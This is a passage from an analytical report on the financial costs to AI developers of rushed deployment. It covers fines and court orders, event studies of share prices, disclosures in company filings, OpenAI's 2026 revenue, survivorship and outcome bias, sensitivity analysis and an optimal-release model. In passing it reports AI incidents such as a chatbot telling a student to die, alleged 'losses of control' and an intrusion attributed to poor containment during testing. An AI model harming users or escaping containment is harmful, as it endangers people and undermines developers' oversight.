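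California's suit could therefore be trivial or very expensive for OpenAI, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control and made both defendants pay the full $2,500 for each, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of such a company's revenue. But California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, so the court could count misleading statements instead. California courts made Johnson & Johnson pay about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted a million violations (a number invented for illustration) by each OpenAI entity at the full rate, the penalty would be $5 billion, or more than a month's revenue.

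Florida's higher rate of $10,000 per violation makes large totals easier to reach. Its attorney general has spoken of penalties of up to billions of dollars, and one billion would require 100,000 violations. A court would first have to find that OpenAI had broken the law, and it could then award much less than the maximum.

Most of the sums that courts have set or companies have agreed to pay are small relative to revenue. Italy's fine against OpenAI, before a court annulled it, was about a day and a half of the company's 2024 revenue of roughly $3.7 billion. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. The comparison with total revenue is relevant to a company deciding whether to launch worldwide, and the comparison with Italian revenue to one deciding whether to stay in Italy.

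The sums can be much higher. Besides losing in New Mexico, Meta agreed in August 2026 to a settlement worth up to $18 billion, around 9% of its 2025 revenue, over claims by nearly every state that its platforms harmed children. The case was about the design of social networks that had been running for years, so it is evidence that penalties for harming users can be large, but not evidence about the size of penalties for rushed deployment.

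### When an order costs more than a fine

Unlike a fine, which is paid once, an order can restrict a company's products for years. For example, if a court made a company with $50 billion in annual revenue delay a new model that would have raised revenue by 5%, a one-month delay would cost about $208 million in sales. That equals the penalties for about 83,000 violations at $2,500 each. With these invented figures, the delay would cost more than most of the penalties in the table.

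In most of the actual cases, restrictions and other orders mattered more than the fines or penalties. Cruise's suspension mattered far more than its $2.1 million in penalties, and the month-long loss of the Italian market is now most of what the Garante's case cost OpenAI. In New Mexico, the judge's further relief was about 50% larger than the jury's penalty. Rite Aid is an exception. It paid no fine and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, but it said it had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement, so the ban probably cost it very little.

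An order also hurts a developer more if it does not bind competitors. If California alone forced OpenAI to spend longer on each model, other developers could release theirs in the meantime. OpenAI has told the states that it wants rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", and Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar child-safety measures soon after its own settlement. Both companies seem to regard being the only one under restrictions as a serious disadvantage.

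Most of the orders that could cost AI developers a great deal have been requested but not issued. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from building models without outside guardrails, and the eight states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Either order could cost OpenAI far more than any fine on record against an AI developer. Courts may be reluctant to go that far, and a judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, which AI researchers don't agree on.

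## Share prices, sales and company accounts after AI failures

An AI failure can drive away customers or make investors less willing to fund a company. These losses are harder to see than fines and court orders, which are on the public record. Researchers have looked for them in share prices and company filings.

Share prices are useful evidence because they should reflect every cost investors expect, including the cost of lawsuits not yet filed. If investors think a failure will cost a company $1 billion in today's money, its market value should fall by about $1 billion when they hear the news. But share prices also move for many other reasons.

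### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as estimating what would have happened without the event and comparing that with what happened.

The economist first uses earlier data, often from several months, to work out how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the share's return that this relationship does not explain:

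abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The economist then adds up the abnormal returns over a few days. These usually include the day before the announcement, in case the news leaked, and the day after, in case investors reacted slowly.

A hypothetical company worth $40 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and its chatbot fails in public on a Tuesday.

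| Day | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.5% | −2.3% |

The shares fell by about 3.5%, but they would probably have fallen by 1.2% anyway. The failure therefore seems to have cost shareholders 2.3%, or $920 million.

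That estimate is very uncertain. If the company's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, its three-day total varies by 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 points. A loss of at least 2.3% would happen by chance in nearly one in five three-day periods. The calculation also can't separate the effect of the failure from that of other company news on the same days, which is one reason the fall in Alphabet's shares after the Bard advertisement is hard to interpret. Averaging over many failures reduces both problems.

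### Two studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) used this method on 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' market value. Share prices fell more at small firms than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

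The result for small firms doesn't mean they lose more money. A $20 million loss is 2% of the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.001% for one worth $2 trillion. With enough similar cases, an event study could easily detect the loss at the small company, but it would never detect it at the large one. Recent failures could have a larger effect because companies may depend more on AI than they used to, or because investors may pay more attention when it fails.

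The accuracy result gives the most support to the claim that rushed deployment leads to costly failures, because inaccurate answers are among the easiest faults to measure before release. But Song and colleagues studied AI failures in general and didn't separate out rushed products. Another team could sort the 120 cases by how much the product was tested before release and check whether share prices fell more after the failures of rushed products. It would also need to measure how share prices reacted to the launches. If a company's shares rose by 4% because it launched early, then fell by 2% when the product failed, it would still have gained from rushing.

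Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five US firms in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* and estimated a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04%. That is more than twice the worst fall in Alphabet's shares after the Bard error.

Five firms are too few for such a precise figure to be a reliable guide to other companies. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average loss would be 21%, and the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval from a 65% loss to a 23% gain. If all five lost close to 21%, the interval would be much narrower, but they could still all differ from other companies in some way that affected their losses.

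Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, or struggling firms may have more incidents, perhaps because they spend less on checking. Struggling firms' shares also tend to be volatile, which would make a very large loss more likely for reasons unrelated to AI.

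The same study found a loss of 0.13% over three days across the financial industry. This is relevant to Wooldridge's warning that one AI disaster could damage a whole field, because it suggests that a failure at one company can hurt others. But the effect is tiny. If financial shares as a group typically stray from the market by 0.5 percentage points a day, the average of five three-day periods has a standard error of about 0.39 percentage points, three times the estimated loss.

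### What happened to the evidence on cyber incidents

Economists have used event studies to estimate the cost of cyberattacks since 2003, and most concluded that the victims' share prices fall. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, using incidents from 2012 to 2022 that they identified from news headlines. Their sample covered 119 North American firms, according to the earlier version of the study by Celeny and colleagues.

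The victims lost an average of 0.89% of their market value over three days, for a total of $277 billion. The average loss was significant well below the 1% level by the standard test, so chance alone would very rarely produce it. But it was no longer statistically significant after Maréchal and colleagues corrected the test for two problems.

One problem is that a bad day for the industry can push down several AI companies' share prices at once. If two of them have failures that week, the standard test treats the two falls as independent evidence. Subtracting the return of the whole market removes only part of the shared shock. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) describes a day in October when a report about OpenAI's revenue helped send the Nasdaq index down 1.25% and hit chipmakers and cloud companies. An unrelated chatbot failure at one of those companies that day would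 have looked more expensive than it was.

Share prices also often become more volatile around an incident. When they do, a test that estimates the noise from calmer months will overstate the statistical significance of a price change.

The effect of shared shocks depends on the number of events, *n*, and the average correlation between their abnormal returns, *ρ*:

standard error of the average = (σ ÷ √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

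Here σ is the typical variation in one company's three-day total, which was 2.6 points in the chatbot example. With 120 independent events, the average loss would have to reach about 0.5% to be statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.05 between events, it would have to reach about 1.2%, and if volatility also rose by half around the events, about 1.8%. With these invented inputs, a loss of 0.89% looks very convincing if the events are treated as independent, but it isn't statistically significant once the correlation is included.

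Cyber incidents may still be harmful. The best estimate of the average loss is 0.89%, although the true figure could be zero. Maréchal and colleagues also found larger average losses from data breaches (1.3% of company value, or $1.9 billion) and from incidents at healthcare firms (5.2%, or $1.2 billion). These results deserve some caution, because testing many categories will probably produce a few large effects by chance. The team found no evidence that financial firms were more sensitive than others, which makes a typical loss of 21% after AI incidents at financial firms harder to believe.

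The abstracts of the two AI studies do not mention either correction, so readers should check how each study calculated its standard errors before relying on its results. Shared shocks are probably at least as serious a problem for AI, because a few companies account for most recorded incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents it could match to company filings. An average over many incidents at five large technology companies contains much less independent evidence than the number of incidents suggests.

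Three days may also be too short to capture the loss of customers. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that companies' shares lost 3.5% over the year after a data breach. Banks in the study lost deposits, and other companies had large falls in sales. This is evidence that customers can act on a damaged reputation, but the effect is hard to measure from share prices. Over 250 trading days, a daily variation of 1.5 points grows to about 24 points for a single company, so a researcher needs a great many cases to detect a loss of 3.5%.

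A small fall in share price may also mean that investors had expected trouble. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2026 study by Jiang and others found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk. An event study measures only how prices react to unexpected news, so it can miss a large cost that investors had anticipated.

Trouble that investors expect could instead show up as a difference in average returns, because they usually want higher returns for holding risky shares. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk and found consistent evidence of such a difference for only one kind of risk, misinformation. Even that result may have little to do with faulty products, since news in this category was mostly about AI governance, regulation and the information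 environment.

### AI incidents in company filings

US law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If AI failures often cost companies a lot of money, their filings should contain some evidence of the losses.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. For 1,901 of them, a company that provided or deployed the system had made filings both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models, with human checks, to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, then looked for matches between the two.

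| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

This is a generous test, because a general warning about the same kind of harm counts as disclosure. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings before the incident and did so again afterward, so the incident falls in the top row. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

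In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched company filings for mentions of 307 AI incidents involving 21 listed companies, covering the twelve months after each incident. They found specific disclosures of four incidents and mentions of a related lawsuit or investigation for three more. None of these seven was among the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI.

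The filings can't show that the other failures cost almost nothing, though many may have. Companies judge whether a loss is material relative to their whole business. At a company with $400 billion in annual revenue, a $100 million loss is 0.025% of sales, so investors may not care about it. The same loss could easily wipe out everything the company had hoped to earn from the faulty product. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that Amazon's size explains why it had previously disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents.

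Companies can also change what they disclose without any change in costs. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed, but in the first half of 2026, 26% did. AI failures are unlikely to have become so much more expensive in under four years. Disclosure rose for many kinds of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, so companies were probably just writing more about AI. They also prefer to write about good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on the form that companies use to announce important events, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive.

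Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they observed disclosures rather than costs. An incident missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. In one undisclosed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. People who lose a source of news have nobody obvious to sue, unlike a passenger in a crashed car, who can sue the manufacturer. The difference in disclosure fits the cynical view that rushing can be profitable when other people bear the harm, although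 the study did not measure whether any company had rushed.

### Losses in the accounts

Two of the four incidents with specific disclosures involved large costs. Zillow, an American property website, lost about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes. After suspending driverless taxis at Cruise, General Motors recorded $478 million in restructuring costs there, more than 200 times what Cruise paid in official penalties.

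These figures don't represent AI failures in general, because incidents with large financial effects are the most likely to appear in filings. For comparison, Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000. If AI failures are similar, most developers that rush will pay very little and a few will pay a great deal.

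Banks' financial accounts can be used to measure losses that journalists haven't reported. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, estimated US banks' investment in AI from the number of AI specialists they employed. Banks that had invested more had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from outside fraud, problems with clients and system failures. The link was stronger at banks with weak risk management.

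This is some of the better evidence that weak checking makes AI more expensive, because it includes small losses as well as disasters. But banks that hire many AI specialists may also do more of their business online, where they are easier targets for fraud. Weak risk management also doesn't necessarily mean that a bank rushed its deployment.

Abandoned projects, such as those in the S&P Global survey, are an even poorer measure of haste. Lazzaro quotes a consultant who attributes many failed projects to companies choosing the wrong problem or the wrong kind of AI. The article also describes Tines, a software company whose AI project failed 70 times in a year before it worked. Tines kept reworking the system to make it secure and private enough for its customers while competitors released similar products, so its failed attempts were a sign of caution rather than haste.

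### OpenAI's sales and valuation after July 2026

OpenAI has no public share price, so nobody can do an ordinary event study of the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company disclosed on 21 July 2026. The financial evidence is mostly leaked figures, which were poor by the autumn.

*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. This figure, which projects revenue from a short period over a full year, had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

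OpenAI was also struggling to raise money. In September, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had cut these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $11 billion by the start of December.

The timing does not suggest that customers left as soon as they heard about the intrusion. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that sales grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, and more than three-quarters of the third quarter came after the disclosure. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in that quarter. These customers have a lot to lose from a security failure, so they should have been among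 the first to leave. But a delayed effect is possible, because large companies can take months to change suppliers and some of the growth may have come from contracts they signed before July.

Forlini and Landymore both report that the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame for the flat sales. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of the model and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Forlini also describes growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Neither article mentions the July intrusion, which suggests that the intrusion wasn't the main cause. This evidence is weak, however, because the reports rely on anonymous sources and customers don't have to explain why they aren't spending more.

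Neither article shows that OpenAI rushed GPT-6.2, and a model can disappoint customers even after months of testing, especially if a competitor has just released a better one. If OpenAI did rush it, the flat sales could be a cost of haste, even though they did not result from a safety incident.

The wider market explains part of OpenAI's fundraising trouble. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. Anthropic's experience supports this explanation. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 25% below the $2 trillion people first expected, whereas OpenAI had cut its target valuation by only about 11%.

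By early December, however, the market no longer fully explained OpenAI's continuing struggle to find investors. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their initial price on 4 December. Investors had reasons to hesitate that were specific to OpenAI, including its flat sales, an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and a forecast that it would use up $45 billion in cash over the year. The lawsuits that followed the intrusion may have added to their doubts.

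If $50 billion is 20% below expectations, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. If the intrusion caused only a tenth of the $12.5 billion gap, it would be costing the company $1.25 billion a year in sales, far more than most of the penalties AI developers have paid. That loss would result from poor containment during testing, though, not from rushed deployment.

Usage data could help settle the question. Forlini cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, as evidence that Google is gaining customers. A researcher could use such data instead of share prices, estimating how OpenAI's usage normally moved with its rivals' and checking whether it fell below the expected level after 21 July. The comparison would cover only about six weeks, because the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September gave customers a new reason to change their behaviour.

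## How survivorship and hindsight distort the record

Better sales data would settle the question only if they included companies that had closed, and if someone had classified each launch as hasty or careful before knowing its outcome. Most of the evidence on AI failures meets neither condition, so it is open to both survivorship bias and outcome bias. Either bias can greatly change the apparent effect of haste, and the two can work in opposite directions.

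Suppose developers make 100 hasty launches and 100 careful ones, and 20 of the hasty launches and 10 of the careful ones end in a serious failure. Hasty launches therefore fail twice as often. The table uses these invented numbers to show what a researcher would find if the data were incomplete or mislabelled.

| What goes wrong with the data | Hasty launches that fail | Careful launches that fail | Apparent ratio |
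|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Half of the hasty failures close the firm and vanish | 10 of 90 (11%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.1 |
| People later call half of the careful failures rushed | 25 of 105 (24%) | 5 of 95 (5%) | 4.5 |
| Both of the above | 15 of 95 (16%) | 5 of 95 (5%) | 3.0 |
| Reporters notice 90% of hasty failures but 60% of careful ones | 18 of 100 (18%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 3.0 |
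| Half of the hasty failures haven't happened yet | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 |

### Companies that disappear

Rushing looks almost harmless in the example because half of the hasty failures close the company and vanish from the record, while all of the careful failures remain. If half of the careful failures also vanished, 5 of 95 careful launches would appear to fail and the ratio of hasty to careful failure rates would be 2.1, which is close to the truth. Survivorship bias therefore hides the effect of haste only if a failed launch is more likely to close a company that rushed. That is plausible for start-ups, which may rush because they are short of money and then have none left for repairs.

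Marketing researchers had a similar problem when they studied whether it pays to be first in a market. Two widely used databases contained only surviving businesses, and in studies based on them, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, searched old articles and books for the companies that had really been first in 36 product categories, from safety razors to video recorders. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed. Leaving out the failures nearly doubled the pioneers' average share, from 10% to 19%. The remaining gap between 19% and 30% probably came from other problems, such as how the databases defined a pioneer. The study didn't examine cutting tests, but advice to launch AI products early often relies on the same belief that being first pays.

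Survivorship bias can also make rushing look profitable when it isn't. Suppose each hasty launch in the example earns $10 million if it succeeds and loses $40 million if it fails. The 80 successes earn $800 million and the 20 failures lose $800 million, so rushing breaks even. If half of the failures go unrecorded, the remaining 90 launches seem to have earned an average of $4.4 million each. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, the management scholar Jerker Denrell argues that risky practices with no relation to performance among all companies can seem to improve it among the survivors. The same problem affects research on investment funds. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, 1992) uses numerical examples to show that leaving out closed funds can make past returns seem to predict future ones, strongly enough to account for the published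 evidence that they do.

Careful companies can disappear too, if they run out of money before they have anything to sell. Suppose that 120 companies chose to be careful and 20 of them closed while still testing. The failure rate among careful launches is still 10%, because those 20 companies never launched. But counting those closures, 30 of the 120 careful companies ended badly (25%), compared with 20 of the 100 hasty ones (20%). Haste would then be better for the companies even though it was worse for customers. A dataset that starts on launch day can't show this, because it leaves out the companies that closed during testing.

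### Judging a launch by its result

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a well-known 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The researchers told some participants that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, then asked them to rate the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the odds were the same. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision about 0.64 standard deviations lower after a failure.

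If journalists and lawyers judge product launches in the same way, they will call some careful launches rushed because those launches failed. In the example, relabelling half of the careful failures raises the ratio from 2 to about 4.5. Relabelling can also make haste look harmful when it has no effect. If 10 of 100 hasty launches and 10 of 100 careful ones failed, the same relabelling would give 15 failures in 105 "hasty" launches and 5 in 95 "careful" ones, a ratio of 2.7.

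People also label decisions differently once they know the outcome. Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that people take a good outcome as a sign of "visionary management" and a bad one as a sign of "reckless behavior". In one of the marketing databases, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in the same market. Another study counted Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found one that had gone on sale 14 years earlier. People may likewise describe a quick AI launch as agile, not hasty, if it succeeded. If researchers counted half of the 80 hasty successes in the example as careful, 20 of 60 hasty launches (33%) and 10 of 140 careful ones (7%) would seem to fail, a ratio of 4.7.

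Outcome bias is much less of a problem in the medical-device studies than in lawsuits and press commentary, because the studies took their information on clinical testing from summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, usually before anyone knows whether it will be recalled.

### Trouble before the launch and costs long after it

A company may rush because it is already failing. One that will run out of cash in March may launch in February whether or not the product is ready. When a researcher later finds that hasty companies have worse finances, the poor finances may have caused the haste (reverse causation). Early entry can also look more beneficial than it is if strong companies find it easier to be early. Golder and Tellis cite work by Van Honacker and Day suggesting that pioneers may have large market shares because they perform better, not because they entered first.

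Financial trouble can also be a confounder, so the figures in the first row of the table could arise even if haste did no damage. Suppose that, whether or not a launch is rushed, 30% of launches by companies in financial trouble fail, compared with 5% of launches by healthy companies.

| | Companies in trouble | Healthy companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 18 failures in 60 launches | 2 failures in 40 launches | 20 failures in 100 launches |
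| Careful | 6 failures in 20 launches | 4 failures in 80 launches | 10 failures in 100 launches |

Hasty launches fail twice as often overall, but only because struggling companies made more of them. A researcher would need to know how much money each company had before it chose a launch date to detect this.

Reporters and lawyers give large companies more attention, which can also distort the ratio. If large companies rush more often than small ones, and failures are recorded at the rates in the first table (90% and 60%), the ratio rises from 2 to 3. If small companies do most of the rushing, the same difference in attention would make rushing look safer than it is.

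Recent launches have had less time to go wrong. Among the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalls took about three years or more. These figures are probably too low, since some devices will have been recalled after the study ended. Legal costs can be just as slow to appear: the Raine family sued OpenAI about 15 months after the launch of GPT-4o. If developers have been cutting their tests in the past year or two, many of the resulting costs are still to come, and a comparison with older, more careful launches will underestimate the cost of rushing.

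### Setting limits on the error

Researchers can't always remove these errors, but they can calculate how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. One approach, from the economist Charles Manski, is to work out the best and worst cases for the missing data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends this approach for AI incident databases and notes that the range of possible answers widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

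Even a modest amount of missing data can leave open whether haste is harmful at all. Suppose a researcher studies 100 hasty launches and 100 careful ones but can't find out what happened to 10 of each. Among the rest, 18 hasty launches and 9 careful ones failed. If all the missing careful launches failed and none of the missing hasty ones did, hasty launches failed 0.95 times as often as careful ones (18 failures against 19). In the opposite case, they failed 3.1 times as often (28 against 9). With 20 of each kind missing, and 16 and 8 failures among the rest, the range is 0.57 to 4.5. Incident databases probably miss far more than 20% of failures, so these bounds would be too wide to be useful unless the researcher assumed something about the missing cases.

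A plausible assumption can make the range much narrower. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, proved that if an exposure raises a risk, the true ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the largest factor by which the exposure distorts reporting. In the fifth row of the first table, failures of rushed deployments are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as failures of careful ones. The observed ratio is 3, so the true ratio is at least 3/1.5 = 2, provided that false reports of failure are also no more than 1.5 times as likely for rushed deployments as for careful ones.

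VanderWeele and Li derive a similar limit for labels that depend on the outcome. In their example, a study in Peru, women who reported little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression. The researchers asked about support and depression at the same time, so depression may have changed how women described their support. A fairly small effect of this kind could explain the whole result. Asking engineers after a failure whether they had felt rushed would have the same weakness.

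For confounders that nobody has measured, a common tool is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced. It builds on a formula for the largest factor *B* by which a confounder could inflate a risk ratio:

B = (R₁ × R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

Here R₁ is how many times the confounder multiplies the risk of failure, and R₂ is how many times as common it is among hasty launches as among careful ones. In the example of companies in trouble, R₁ is 30%/5% = 6 and R₂ is 60%/20% = 3. *B* is therefore 18/8 = 2.25, which is enough to account for an apparent ratio of 2. The E-value is the strength a confounder would need if R₁ and R₂ were equal:

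E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio (RR) of 2, it is 3.4.

The same calculation works for Lee and colleagues' finding that AI devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. An odds ratio can stand in for a risk ratio when fewer than 15% of cases have the outcome, according to the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, and only 6.3% of these devices had a recall. The E-value is 2.8 + √(2.8 × 1.8), or about 5.0. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.6, it is about 2.6.

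To explain away the whole result, an unmeasured factor would have to make a recall about five times as likely and be about five times as common among devices without validation, even after the adjustments Lee and colleagues had already made. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. If both were about 2.6 instead of five, they could bring the lower end of the interval down to 1, and the data would then be compatible with no effect.

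Hardware is a confounder of roughly this strength. In Ren and colleagues' data, devices that include hardware were 5.8 times as likely to have a recall as software alone, and about a quarter of the devices included it. If the ratio of 5.8 is the same with and without validation, hardware could explain all of the 2.8 only if it was in about 53% of the unvalidated devices and 5% of the validated ones, which seems unlikely. A split of 39% and 17%, which is quite believable, would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to 1. Data on individual devices would show the real split. Until someone checks it, the association is too strong to dismiss but doesn't establish that missing validation causes recalls.

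*Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* argues that an E-value adds no information because it rises almost in line with the original estimate, that no general rule can determine when an E-value is too small, and that an automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. These are fair points, and the figure of 5.0 means little until someone compares it with a real potential confounder, such as hardware. But many researchers don't consider confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, cite a survey in which 52 of 69 papers without E-values apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

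The E-value also accounts only for confounding, and small errors of different kinds can add up. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, show that multiplying the separate factors gives an upper limit on their combined effect. Suppose that faults in unvalidated devices are 1.5 times as likely to lead to a recorded recall, perhaps because larger companies make them. Suppose also that a confounder triples the risk of recall and is twice as common among unvalidated devices, which gives a *B* of 6/4 = 1.5. Dividing the interval's lower end of 1.6 by either factor gives 1.07, just above 1. Dividing by both gives 0.71, and the main estimate falls from 2.8 to 1.2. A researcher who checked the two problems separately would wrongly conclude that together they could not explain the result.

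### A study that would avoid these errors

A better study would start with a list of products that developers have announced but not yet launched. The list would supply the denominator, which Srivastava and Sah include among the requirements for a credible study of AI incidents, and it would include companies that run out of money while testing. It should cover small developers, because a sample of famous ones would have survivorship bias from the start.

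Next, at least two people would rate each launch for haste, either beforehand or soon enough afterwards that nobody could know the result. Srivastava and Sah suggest aiming for agreement between experts above 0.75 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers should also record likely confounders, such as each company's cash, size and expected number of users.

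Historical data can work too if the documents date from the period being studied. Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books, and looked for sources written while each market was emerging. In a 1965 magazine article they quote, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains" is Howard Johnson's, though a modern reader would probably think of McDonald's. For AI launches, the equivalent sources would be system cards and any internal pre-release schedules and messages that come out in court.

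A study of AI launches would have to include companies that later closed or merged. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, did this for mutual funds by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate what its investors had received. The study of AI launches could treat Humane the same way, by comparing the $116 million HP paid with what investors had put in.

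Every launch would also need the same follow-up period. One year would be too short, since more than half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' data happened later than that. Three years would cover most of the recalls, although some lawsuits would still be undecided.

If hasty launches failed 20% of the time and careful ones 10%, a study with 100 of each would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 of each, which is far more feasible than the 8,000 of each needed if the effect were as small as in the drug data.

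Such a study would still not be an experiment, because developers would choose which launches to rush. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, warns that even a follow-up study designed to imitate a clinical trial can't deal adequately with some kinds of confounding. A manager's private doubts about a product may be one such confounder. Pearce argues for combining evidence from several kinds of study.

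New rules could help researchers study the effects of haste by making some developers test for longer, whatever their managers think. Srivastava and Sah propose using legal thresholds and staggered changes in the law to study the effects of automation, and both would also work for haste. For example, if a law set a minimum testing period only for companies above a certain revenue, researchers could compare launches by companies just above the threshold with those by companies just below it.

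## When waiting pays the developer, and what that means for voluntary safety

Unless a law sets a minimum testing period, developers choose their own launch dates, and if they consider only their finances, they will wait only as long as waiting saves them money. In 1980 the software researchers Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel published a model of this choice that uses only five numbers and shows where a developer's interest differs from everyone else's.

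### The cheapest time to release

Suppose a product has *a* faults when testing starts, and testers find the remaining ones at a rate *b* per week. They find many faults early on and fewer later, because fewer are left. After *T* weeks the expected number still in the product is:

faults left = a × e^(−bT)

A fix costs c₁ before release and c₂ after it. Each week of delay costs c₃, which includes the testing itself and can also include the sales a developer loses by launching later. Every fault costs at least c₁, and those that testers miss cost an extra c₂ − c₁, so:

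total cost = a × c₁ + (c₂ − c₁) × a × e^(−bT) + c₃ × T

The first term is the same whatever the developer does. The second falls as testing continues and the third rises. Another week is worthwhile as long as it saves more on faults than it costs in delay. At time *T*, testers are finding ab × e^(−bT) faults a week, and each one saves c₂ − c₁. The developer should stop when the weekly saving has fallen to the weekly cost:

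ab(c₂ − c₁) × e^(−bT) = c₃

Solving for *T* gives the cheapest release time:

T* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c₂ − c₁) ÷ c₃)

If this is negative, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, and the developer should release at once.

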